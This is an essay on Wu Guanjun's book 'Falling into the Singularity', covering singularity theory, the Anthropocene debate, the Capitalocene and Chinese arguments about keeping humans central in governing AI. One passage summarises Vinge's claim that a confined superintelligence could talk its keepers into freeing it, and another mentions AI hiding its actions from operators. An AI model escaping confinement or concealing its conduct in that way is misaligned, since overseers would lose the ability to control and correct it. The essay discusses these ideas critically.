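# Wu Guanjun's "Falling into the Singularity": Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene

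## Wu Guanjun and the two ideas his book joins

*Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene* (陷入奇点：人类世政治哲学研究) is a book by Wu Guanjun, a political theorist at East China Normal University in Shanghai. The Commercial Press in Beijing published the first edition in 2021 and a second in 2023. The title joins two ideas from different fields. The technological singularity, from computing and science fiction, is a supposed point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. The Anthropocene, from geology and Earth science, is the proposed name for a period in which human activity is a main force shaping the Earth's climate, life and rock record.

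OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two editions, so Wu wrote the 2021 text before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. The advanced AI most familiar to Chinese readers at that time was probably AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### From Lacan to technopolitics

Wu took a doctorate in philosophy at Monash University and spent much of the following period interpreting Chinese thought through the ideas of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. An older faculty page at East China Normal University lists six books, from *Multiple Modernities* (2002) to *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014), whose subtitle describes it as "a Lacanian analysis of contemporary Chinese thought". Lacan held that people's sense of being whole rests on fantasy, which covers a lack that nothing can fill. Wu applied this idea to nations. The University of Göttingen's *Guanjun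 Wu's brief CV* lists two such articles from 2016, "Narrating a Fantasmatic Unity", on Chinese-language writing about China as a civilisational subject, and a psychoanalysis of China's new nationalism.

Wu also translated *Homo Sacer*, by the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, into Chinese. Agamben took the title from a figure in Roman law, a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder, and argued that sovereign power rests on deciding whose life has political standing and whose is merely "bare life". (Agamben later borrowed the term "anthropological machine" from Furio Jesi, an Italian scholar of myth, and used it for the ways in which thought and politics define the human by shutting something out as less than human.)

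Wu continued this earlier work after turning to technology. The Göttingen CV lists technopolitics first among Wu's interests and Lacanian psychoanalysis last, and in August 2021 Wu was still publishing a Lacanian reinterpretation of ancient Chinese thought. Technopolitics is the study of how technologies take part in politics rather than merely serve it. East China Normal University's current profile, *Wu Guanjun*, adds a recent focus on political ecology. According to the profile, one result of that focus, the article "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics", appeared in the same year as the book. It discusses China's ecological politics in the face of Gaia, the French thinker Bruno Latour's name for an Earth that reacts to what people do. Wu now also heads the university's Singularity Institute and its team on AI governance.

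### What "singularity" means

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does at x = 0. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes it as the point where a graph goes to infinity and no longer gives physically useful results.

Some kinds of growth can produce such a point, but exponential growth cannot. The following example does not come from Wu. Let x be the level of some technology, and x₀ its level at the start. Suppose first that it grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx, so that x = x₀e^(kt). With k = 0.1 per year and x₀ = 1, the level doubles about every 6.9 years. It reaches roughly 22,000 after a century and remains finite at every later date.

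Now suppose the rate is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx². This might happen if a better technology both gave its makers more to build on and made them quicker at building. Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(kx₀), which is year 10 with the same numbers.

| Year | Growth proportional to x | Growth proportional to x² |
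|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years. No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by year 10.

Physicists face the same ambiguity. Their Chinese word for a singularity is 奇点, the word in Wu's title. The astrophysicist Wu Zhongchao (1996) wrote in *无边界宇宙没有奇性* ("A universe without boundary has no singularity") that the geometry of space-time, causality and the laws of physics all fail at such a point. General relativity predicts one singularity inside a black hole, where an event horizon hides it from outside observers, and another at the beginning of the universe, where nothing hides it. But Wu Zhongchao argues that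 the singularities disappear in James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's quantum model of the universe. A singularity may therefore be a defect in a theory rather than something that exists in the world. Writers on technology borrowed the word and its ambiguity, and they seldom make clear whether they mean a break in history or only a point beyond which their forecasts fail.

The borrowing began with the mathematician John von Neumann, who discussed with Stanislaw Ulam how accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", as Ulam recalled in 1958. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. The result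 would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its usual name and a wide audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence was its essence, and that without such intelligence technology would bring only a glut of riches. He named four routes to the Singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would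 be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's most important claim for political philosophy is that nobody can stop the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first, even if all the world's governments are in deadly fear of the outcome. He also thought that confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually think of helpful advice that incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without such rules. He concluded that people could only set the initial conditions. The argument is weak where it assumes that competition would defeat any agreement between governments. That is a large claim about politics, and Vinge offers little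 defence of it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies and other evolving systems tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate, and the book predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. But exponential growth, in the middle column of the table, has no mathematical singularity, so 2045 has to be a threshold that Kurzweil chose on a smooth curve. His forecast also fits oddly with Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, since nobody could then extend a trend line through it.

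The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished these uses. In the loose sense, "singularity" means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers illustrates the strict sense with an early argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines that design their own processors double their speed after two years, then after one more, then after six months. As in the right-hand column above, the intervals add up to a finite time. Chalmers grants that the infinity is physically impossible. He takes the core meaning to be Good's explosion, which needs no infinity, and gives it premises that a critic can attack one at a time: there will be AI at the human level; soon afterwards, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far above the most intelligent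 human as that human is above a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

That last clause allows for active prevention by governments, which Vinge had ruled out. There are also technical doubts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observe that improvement in any one technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, steep at first and then flat. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so past acceleration alone doesn't show that an explosion is coming.

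Chinese readers met a sensational version of the singularity idea some years before Wu's book. Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), describes how an American blogger's long post based on Kurzweil spread on the messaging service WeChat within weeks of its appearance, under a title announcing that AI had reached the singularity. Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the post's hand-drawn charts had no real data and asked whether the theory was science or junk. A year later, just after AlphaGo's victory, *奇点降临* (2016) ("The singularity arrives"), an article in a Chinese science journal, defined the true singularity as the point at which a program can produce a more powerful program, and judged that deep learning was close to it or already past it. This overestimated AlphaGo, which improved by adjusting networks that its engineers had designed and did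 not design its own successor.

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were claiming that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive said so in July, and that an expert denied that a recent security breach involving OpenAI proved it. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), introducing it with the remark that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He pointed to AI that now works at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) summed up the mood among Silicon Valley's leaders as a belief that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. Change on that scale is real, but it is a singularity only in Chalmers's loose sense. Good's explosion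 requires machines that design better machines in a self-sustaining chain, and people's struggle to keep up does not show that such a chain exists. Still, the loose sense suits Wu's title rather well, because the title's verb, 陷入, is the one Chinese speakers use for sinking into mud or into a crisis, which happens gradually.

### The Anthropocene and the vote of March 2024

The Chinese for Anthropocene, 人类世, ends in the geologists' word for an epoch, a subdivision of a period. Xinmin Weekly (2021), in an article on *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* by Sun Zhouxing, another Commercial Press book, explains that we live in the Quaternary period, whose latest epoch, the Holocene, began 11,700 years ago as the last glaciation ended. The geologist Aleksei Pavlov proposed a human epoch in 1922, but the present debate dates from 2000, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist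 Eugene Stoermer argued that the Holocene was over and that "Anthropocene" should name its successor.

Geologists want evidence in the ground before they make an epoch official. The evidence Sun lists includes radioactive elements from bombs and nuclear waste, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, vast quantities of concrete, plastic and aluminium, changes to the land surface since industrialisation, and nitrogen from fertiliser. Supporters of the proposal also needed a "golden spike", a layer at a specific site to mark the boundary. They chose mud from Crawford Lake in Canada and the year 1952, close to the start of the steep post-war rise in human impact that environmental historians call the Great Acceleration.

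The proposal failed in March 2024, after some fifteen years of debate, when twelve of the twenty-two members of the international subcommission responsible for the Quaternary voted against it, according to *Anthropocene Boundaries and Planetary Political Thinking*, an essay on what the decision means for political theory. Some people alleged procedural irregularities and challenged the vote's validity. The members rejected a new formal epoch with a boundary at 1952, but they did not deny that humans affect the planet. One alternative is to keep the word without the epoch and treat the Anthropocene as an "event" that is still going on and intensifying.

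Scholars outside geology had long been using the word "Anthropocene" for their own purposes. *The Politics of the Anthropocene* gives perhaps the plainest reason for a political theorist to use it. States and capitalist markets arose towards the end of about 12,000 years in which the Earth system was unusually stable. That stability is now ending, and they persist even though they may be failing disastrously to cope. *The Anthropocene and the Global Environmental Crisis* argues more philosophically that if humankind is a geological force, then political science, law, economics and philosophy can no longer treat society and nature as separate. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, whom *Anthropocene Boundaries and Planetary Political Thinking* discusses at length, adds a distinction between the global and the planetary. The global concerns the human history of trade, empire and development, where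 the usual question is whether development is sustainable. The planetary concerns whether the Earth stays habitable, for humans or for anything else.

None of these arguments depends on a golden spike, so the vote does little to weaken them. Other objections are more serious. Some critics complain that using the prefix means blaming *anthropos*, humanity as a whole, for what a particular economic system did (hence the rival name Capitalocene). Julia Nordblad doubts that the concept's treatment of time helps anyone think about political action. Her doubt has some merit, because a story told in epochs readily turns into fatalism, whether cheerful (human ingenuity and geoengineering will deliver a "good Anthropocene") or gloomy (civilisation is already lost). Vinge's idea of an unstoppable Singularity encourages the same fatalism about politics.

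### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Writers on both subjects use the terms "transhumanism" and "posthumanism", which are easy to confuse. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to improve human beings, for example by lengthening their lives, sharpening their minds or uploading their consciousness, and it keeps the human as its starting point. Posthumanism is the view that humans are not the centre or measure of the world and take shape together with other beings and with technology. Hu Yong (2023), in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhuman, posthuman and the possible alienation of the human"), calls transhumanism the heir of humanism and says posthumanism draws attention to humanism's crisis. Vinge's "Post-Human era" is a time when humans no longer run affairs, and someone could dread its coming without being a posthumanist. Wu's sympathy with posthumanism is clear from the subtitle of his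 2023 book on the metaverse and quantum physics, *Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology*.

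## The argument of the 2021 book

*Falling into the Singularity* belongs with two articles Wu published at about the same time, "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics" (2021) and "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene" (*Shandong Social Sciences*, December 2022). East China Normal University lists the book by title and summarizes each article in a sentence. The argument below is a reconstruction from those summaries, the book's title and the thinkers Wu works with. It does not summarize Wu's chapters, and the wording is not Wu's.

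### A singularity without a date

Vinge and Kurzweil treated the singularity as an event and tried to date it. The verb in Wu's title suggests a process that has already begun, so it would be odd to ask when it will arrive. Dai Yuchen, who works in Wu's school at the university, uses the same phrase in *Technological Singularity and Its Limitations* (2024). Dai asks what remains of human beings after they fall into the singularity, and answers, using Lacan and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, that a "negative" subject remains. Roughly, this means that a person is fundamentally a lack rather than a set of abilities, so a machine that matched every human ability would still not match everything a person is.

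Unlike Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, the claim that "we are falling in" is hard to test, because it is compatible with fast progress, slow progress and a long pause. Anyone who makes the claim should say what would count as not falling in. The Anthropocene has a similar problem now that geologists have declined to give it a starting date.

With the dates gone, the argument runs roughly as follows:

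1. Human technology now changes the conditions of human life in ways that nobody fully foresees or steers.
2. The disturbance of the climate and the growth of machine intelligence are both cases of this.
3. States and markets grew up on the assumption that those conditions would stay put, and that only humans act in politics.
4. Climate science and engineering can describe the changes and sometimes reduce them, but they can't settle who should decide, who counts, or what should replace an institution that fails.
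5. So the two cases form one problem, and it belongs to political philosophy.

The argument depends mostly on its claim that states and markets arose in an unusually stable climate and recognise only human actors. The first part is true, but the second is less clear. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave legal personality to the Whanganui River. Existing institutions may be more adaptable than the argument allows.

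The case for political philosophy is stronger. Governments can use a climate model to estimate roughly how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes 2 °C of warming, but they can't use it to decide how India and the United States should divide that amount. Likewise, an engineer might build a machine that follows instructions perfectly and still not know whose instructions it should follow. Arias-Maldonado, in *The politics of technology in the Anthropocene*, complains that political theorists, including those who write about the environment, have neglected how technological change happens and whether anyone can direct it. Hui, in *Machine and Sovereignty*, goes further and treats the polis, the empire and the state as technological phenomena themselves. On that view, technology is part of what a state is, so a theory of the state that leaves it out is incomplete.

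None of this yet shows that the climate and AI are a single problem, because two separate problems could each need political philosophy, as war and inheritance tax do. The obvious places to look for a link are the concepts that Wu takes from Latour and Agamben.

### Gaia

The idea of Gaia, which Wu uses in the 2021 article, began with the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis, who proposed in the 1970s that living things help to keep the Earth habitable. Lovelock sometimes wrote as if the planet were a single organism. In *Facing Gaia*, Latour dropped that idea but kept the interactions between living things. On his account, each living thing alters its surroundings to suit itself, the changes spread to its neighbours, and the "environment" is the combined result, which nobody controls. When people burn coal, for example, the ice sheets shrink and the sea floods farmland.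 Latour sees the Earth in such a sequence as a participant in politics rather than its setting.

In *Possibility of Rebuilding Environmental Ethics in the "Anthropocene"*, Tang and Hu (2022) read Latour as wanting philosophers to re-examine what *anthropos* and "nature" mean, rather than add nature to the list of things that ethics takes into account. On their reading, this is necessary because the problem lies in how Western thought separated the two.

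*Posthumanism at a Crossroads* (2022) makes two objections to Latour. The first is that he erases the difference between organisms, which can have intentions, and material processes such as glaciers, which have interests only figuratively. The second concerns his division of people into "Humans", who carry on as before, and the "Earthbound", who accept that they depend on Gaia. The article argues that once theory has removed nations, states and every other authority, the remaining parties will simply compete and exhaust one another. It reads N. K. Jemisin's *Broken Earth* novels, in which the Earth itself has intentions, as a test of Latour's politics that ends badly. It argues instead for a solidarity among living things that keeps them distinct from rocks and rivers.

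The objection about intentions matters more for AI than for the climate. A government can plan sea walls without deciding whether glaciers have agency, but to deal with AI it needs to know whether a system pursues goals, how it acquired them and whether it will hide them. Latour uses one word for glaciers, bacteria and software agents. This makes it easy to discuss the climate and AI together, but it leaves out intentions, the feature of AI that worries people most.

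The 2021 article moves from the planet to China and, according to the university's summary, analyses the distinctive civilisational character the country shows in its ecological politics. This kind of claim is hard to test. China emits about a third of the world's fossil carbon dioxide and also installs more wind and solar power each year than all other countries combined. A civilisational explanation has to account for China's coal use as well as its solar power, and industrial policy, urban smog and dependence on imported oil already explain much of both.

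The book's argument is also in some tension with Wu's own Lacanian work. A reader of "Narrating a Fantasmatic Unity" would ask why the civilisation that faces Gaia is not another fantasy.

### Who counts as human

Wu translated Agamben's *Homo Sacer*, but the anthropological machine comes from a later book, *The Open* (2002). There Agamben argues that Western thought never found the difference between humans and animals, but produced one by exclusion. In the ancient procedure, people outside the community, such as slaves and barbarians, were treated as animals in human shape. In the modern one, science and politics look for something animal within the human and expel it. The nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel imagined a speechless ape-man as the missing link between apes and people, and Agamben sees the same operation in how the Nazis set Jews apart as not truly human. Both procedures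 create a zone of people who are neither clearly included nor clearly excluded, and whoever draws the line has power over them. Agamben wanted to stop the machine altogether, because drawing a fairer line would only keep it running.

The concept fits AI in one respect. People have long defined themselves by what machines can't do, and have moved the definition from calculation to chess, then Go, then conversation. But Agamben's machine harms those it excludes, and it isn't obvious that a chess program suffers from being excluded. The concept works better as a criticism of the word "humanity", which the best-known critic of the Anthropocene also criticizes.

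Jason W. Moore (2023), in *Our Capitalogenic World*, argues that climate change is "capitalogenic", made by capital, rather than "anthropogenic", made by humans. He is criticising what he calls the Popular Anthropocene, the story of "Man" against "Nature", and not geologists' study of rock layers. He says that the builders of European empires used "Civilization" and "Nature" as ruling ideas, counting themselves as fully Human and assigning most other people to Nature as savages. They could then take these people's lives and work for little or nothing. This was the basis of a strategy he calls Cheap Nature, which supplied cheap labour, food, energy and raw materials. The idea is very close to the anthropological machine, but Moore also identifies who ran it and what they earned. On this account, a scientist who now blames "humans" for climate change is also blaming the descendants of those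 "savages". Moore and Antonacci (2025), in *Good Science Bad Climate Big Lies*, criticise even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for stating that human society causes climate change.

Moore and Andreas Malm, the other leading theorist of the Capitalocene, disagree about when it began. Malm dates it to around 1830, when English mill owners moved to steam power and concentrated production in cities like Manchester, which helped them defeat a militant workforce. Moore dates it to 1492. Famine, disease, a worsening climate and peasant revolt had broken the power of Europe's feudal lords in the fourteenth century. The lords failed to recover that power at home, so they and their bankers sought it in the Americas.

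Moore is right about responsibility, because blaming "humanity" hides the fact that, by most estimates, the richest tenth of the world's people cause about half of its emissions. But 1492 is too early a starting date for an explanation of warming. Carbon dioxide in the air stayed near 280 parts per million until the late eighteenth century, and more than half of all fossil emissions date from after 1990. The Soviet Union is a problem for both men's arguments, since it had abolished private capital and was still the second-largest emitter of the 1980s. Moore might reply that Soviet planners were competing with capitalist states on those states' terms, but that would be a different theory, which blames competition rather than capital.

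The title of Wu's 2022 article takes up the dispute and adds a third name, "Technocene", which defines the age by its technology. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg had already used the word to argue that machines depend on unequal exchange: a steam engine in Manchester needed cheap cotton, and so needed land and labour elsewhere. The university says that Wu's article discusses whether humans can cooperate globally "as bearers of the same civilization" amid ecological upheaval. This question differs from Moore's, which is who caused the crisis.

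That is a reasonable change of subject, because even a just verdict on the past would not remove carbon from the air, but it doesn't answer Moore's objection. For Moore, the word "civilization" was used to sort people into owners and savages, and he would expect an appeal to a shared civilisation to benefit whoever gets to define it. Wu's question is also in some tension with the previous year's article, which credited China with a civilisational character of its own. Perhaps people can share one civilisation and also have several, as they can share a language and have dialects, but a theory of global cooperation has to show how.

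Federico Cugurullo makes a complaint about AI that is close to Moore's. In an article that appeared in Chinese translation in 2026, he denies that humanity is losing control of AI. He argues that a few powerful parties control its creation and spread through decisions nobody else has a vote on, and that talk of runaway machines hides their role. He may well be right about the decisions, but making them doesn't guarantee control over what the systems do, just as owning a reactor doesn't guarantee control over a meltdown. The comparison still gives Wu's pairing a solid basis, since in both cases a few firms and states make the decisions and everyone shares the consequences.

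### Whether the two predicaments are one

Some writers find the link in people's attitudes. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2025) argue that transhumanists take the power humans have used on the natural world and turn it on human nature. Commonweal's review of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* describes an odd alliance between environmentalists who think humanity deserves extinction for its crimes against nature and a second camp that also looks forward to the end of human rule. These links are between ideas about the climate and ideas about technology, so they would hold even if machines never surpassed human intelligence.

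It is harder to establish a link between the predicaments themselves. Both are human-made, global and hard to undo, but these shared features don't make them one problem, since asteroid mining might one day have all three too. It helps to ask whether "singularity" could mean the same thing in each case. The mathematics that follows is not from Wu.

Suppose a first push changes something by an amount A, and feedback makes every change cause a further change f times its own size. The total change is A(1 + f + f² + …), which equals A/(1 − f) if f is below one and grows without limit if f is one or more.

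Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. With such feedbacks included, the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3 °C, which corresponds to f = 0.6. Its likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C gives values of f between about 0.5 and 0.7, at which feedback greatly increases the warming but the warming eventually stops.

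Good's intelligence explosion needs an f of at least one, meaning that each improvement in the machines must make possible another at least as large. Engineers already use AI to help build AI, so the loop exists, but they have no agreed value for f and no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. Russell and Norvig's point about S-shaped curves is in effect a prediction that f will fall as the easy improvements run out. The climate is not in a singularity in this sense, and whether AI is heading for one is an open question.

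The climate has another kind of threshold. Liu, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *人类世科学* ("Anthropocene science"), warn that the Earth system is approaching tipping points from which it can't return. A standard toy model shows how that can happen. In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, x could be the state of an ice sheet and r the pressure on it. At r = 0 the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. If it starts at −1 and r rises slowly, x creeps up to about −0.58. Just past r = 0.385 that resting point disappears, and x runs all the way to about 1.15. If r then returns to 0, x settles at 1, and the system returns to its old state only if r falls below −0.385.

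At the brink, the graph of x against r becomes vertical. A mathematician would call that a singularity, although only the slope is infinite. This kind of singularity also fits the word "falling" better than Good's explosion does, because the approach is slow, the drop is fast and the way back is longer than the way in.

AI could produce a threshold of this kind without an intelligence explosion. If a country handed its tax system, hospitals and power grid to machines over twenty years and stopped training the people who used to run them, it could not return to the old arrangement just by switching the machines off. Liu and colleagues look for something similar in the transition away from fossil fuels, asking which "path dependencies" and entrenched powers a society would have to break. This sense of "singularity" is weaker than the famous one and doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but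 it covers both halves of Wu's title.

Even so, the evidence for global warming is much stronger than the evidence for runaway AI. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores all record the warming. The IPCC finds that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C, so emissions of some 40 billion tonnes a year add half a degree in about 28 years. The main remedy is therefore to cut net emissions to zero, at which point the temperature roughly stops rising. No one can make a similar calculation for runaway AI, and people who accept the danger disagree about the remedy.

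The incentives also differ. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so it is tempted to let others do the work. With AI, a country that holds back fears losing a race. But if its leaders came to believe that winning would destroy them too, they would have a stronger selfish reason to stop than a coal-burning state usually has. An institution designed to prevent free-riding might therefore be the wrong one for stopping a race.

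In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) also treats the two subjects together, but organises the comparison around risk, where people can put probabilities on what may happen, and uncertainty, where they can't. He places geoengineering, along with the political economy of cutting emissions and adapting to warming, in a "small world" of definable choices. The biosphere belongs to a "large world", in which human time overlaps with geological time. He therefore divides the climate problem itself, whereas Wu's title puts the climate and AI side by side. This division corrects the contrast between climate change as a known danger and AI as a speculative one, since nobody can reliably date a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's currents and any hospital can count how often its diagnostic software misses a tumour.

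## What the argument implies for governing advanced AI

Most proposals for governing AI start from human control. People decide what a machine is for, check that it does that and nothing worse, and keep the power to switch it off. Value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, is the engineering side of this idea. Wu's philosophy fits awkwardly with this approach because it holds that humans are not the measure of the world and that technologies already take part in politics. Anyone who accepts those claims will doubt whether governance should put humans on one side and machines on the other. Some Chinese philosophers have developed that doubt into a rival programme that starts from humans and machines living together.

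### Wu on AI, from 2018 to 2024

Wu wrote about AI in articles from about 2018 to 2020, before the 2021 book. The articles cover robots and the anthropological machine (defining humans by exclusion), 竞速统治 (rule by speed), and the case for giving up the 对抗性模型 (the "adversarial model" of humans against machines). None of these phrases is a rule for governing, and the rules suggested below are inferences, not Wu's proposals.

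In an adversarial model, people and machines compete for a fixed stock of power, so every gain for a machine is a loss for people. Films about robot uprisings use this model, as did much of the reporting on AlphaGo. It is a poor guide to ordinary automation. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays may become dependent on the firm that sells it, but it hasn't lost a contest with the software. In such cases, a government that gave up the model would pay more attention to who owns the software, who answers for its mistakes, and whether the radiologists could still work without it. The relationship is still adversarial, though, if a system hides what it is doing from the people who run it.

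Rule by speed, by contrast, suggests a case for human control. The phrase comes from a Chinese rendering of "dromocracy", the French theorist Paul Virilio's word for a society in which power goes to whoever moves fastest. Legislatures are deliberately slow because their members need time to read and debate a bill, while software can trade shares in thousandths of a second. The obvious inference is that someone should make the fast machines wait. American stock exchanges already use this simple form of human control. For most of the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all trading for fifteen minutes so that people can work out what is happening.

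On 10 December 2023 Wu led a conference on technopolitics and global governance, the third in a series on political science "facing the singularity". According to China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars*, its theme was the challenge of "intersecting singularities" such as climate change, AI, great-power competition and American decoupling from Chinese technology. This list stretches the word "singularity" a long way, because decoupling is a policy and a president could reverse much of it by signing an order, unlike the melting of an ice sheet.

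Wu argued for interdisciplinary research because technology affects most aspects of life, not only human life. Wu said AI, climate change and great-power rivalry bring dangers and opportunities that could "fundamentally change what it means to be human or 'intelligent'". In the remarks China Daily reported, Wu named no regulator, law or treaty, and did not say who should govern AI or how.

Other speakers were more specific. Ye Shulan, a colleague of Wu's, said that no country can solve AI's problems alone, yet each is racing to strengthen its own AI, and that even domestic governance is very hard when the technology changes so quickly. Cheng Manli of Peking University gave a reason for the race when she warned that a country slow to adopt AI risks a shrinking economy, fewer jobs and social instability. Shao Yilei, who heads an institute for AI and finance, thought science is beyond human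 control but governments can regulate technology. That distinction is hard to apply to AI, where publishing a research result can mean releasing the model itself.

Two days earlier, negotiators in the European Union had agreed on the AI Act. Yang Yifan, another colleague, saw it as a basis for China and Europe to cooperate on shared security concerns, and perhaps as a starting point for global rules. China's own rules on generative AI had come into force that August, so China Daily was wrong to call the Act the world's first attempt to regulate the use of AI.

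East China Normal University lists one later book on these subjects, *See You Again, Sapiens: Techno-Politics and the Posthuman Condition* (Peking University Press, 2024). The English title loses a double meaning in the Chinese, where 再见 is the everyday word for "goodbye" but literally means "see again". The two meanings would give a government different tasks. If *Homo sapiens* is disappearing, the urgent task is to prevent that, whereas if people only need to reconsider what they are, the task is to revise ideas such as legal responsibility, which is much less urgent.

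### The case for keeping the human central

In *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and international relations"), Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), two professors at Peking University, describe AI as "human-like but not human". They base their idea of humanity on two Confucian terms. 仁 is a general sympathy and care for others. 智 is the ability to judge what a particular situation requires when no fixed standard gives the answer, and they find the same ability in Aristotle's practical wisdom.

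AI can imitate both, up to a point. A diagnostic system can recommend the best treatment in the words of a kind doctor, but according to Tang and Pang it feels nothing of the patient's fear, and a chatbot can win someone's affection without returning it. This view rests on a claim about free will. Mencius observed that anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity, and not because they want the parents' gratitude or the neighbours' praise. Engineers can make a language model's output more varied by raising a setting called temperature, but Tang and Pang argue that freedom under someone else's control is the opposite of free will.

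Tang and Pang also criticise their own discipline. They say scholars of international relations were studying something like artificial intelligence long before computers could talk, because their theories reduce states and leaders to calculators that maximise power or interest. Their counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They say declassified files show how much avoiding nuclear war depended on individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgement, whereas the usual account credits a balance of power. They do not name the best known of these individuals, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who by most accounts refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo.

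Wu concludes that machines may make fewer technical mistakes in routine decisions, but that nearly all important decisions are moral ones, which people shouldn't hand over to machines. Wu asks colleagues to work out a human-centred system for governing AI's risks worldwide, but says more about the system's purpose than about how it would work.

The missile crisis is weaker evidence than it looks. Arkhipov held back, but anger or fear might have led another officer to fire. The case supports giving several people a veto each, as they apparently had on that submarine. This is a good argument for human control, but neither the argument nor the danger depends on whether machines feel anything. Tang and Pang themselves worry about runaway trading systems and automated weapons, which can do harm without an inner life.

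Chen (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the age of AI"), reaches a similar position using the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between reasoning about what is worth doing and reasoning about how to do it. Chen examines the dispute between effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and those who put the alignment of superhuman systems first. Chen then calls on people to hold on to their position as subjects, schools to change how they teach, and countries to cooperate.

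Agamben's concept of the anthropological machine can be used to object to these views, although Wu doesn't apply it to them. Defining humanity by sympathy and judgement excludes some people. A newborn has neither, and a person with advanced dementia may have lost one of them. Tang and Pang partly answer this objection by defining humanity as a possibility that everyone can understand and aspire to, and by questioning whether people's worth should be measured by their abilities. But some people can't aspire to it either. A law that gave "humans" the final say would do better to define them as members of the species, because that definition excludes no person.

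Wu's 2023 remark supports a milder reply. If AI may change what "human" means, legislators have a reason not to write a rich definition of the word into law, but that possibility is not a reason to give machines a share in the decisions.

Some writers think the change has already come. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), argued that civilisation had always rested on the natural language of human brains, and that a machine that had mastered natural language might change civilisation's underlying logic. Wei and Ma, in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*, deny that a posthuman era has arrived. They grant that people already live partly as cyborgs, mixtures of organism and machine. Internet platforms began this, phones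 made it ordinary, and people are now starting to work with machines more like partners. But they argue that none of this has changed the basic form of daily life or philosophers' account of what it is to exist.

This counts against Wang Xingfu more than against Wu. As a philosophical view, posthumanism doesn't depend on a new era having begun, so the absence of one can't refute it. But that also limits its use to a government. If people have always taken shape together with their tools, from flint axes to chatbots, it doesn't identify what is new about AI. Wei and Ma also warn that talk of a new era hides a loss, as people's lives become more superficial and more alike. One remedy they discuss is slowing down, which is also the natural answer to rule by speed.

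### Value symbiosis

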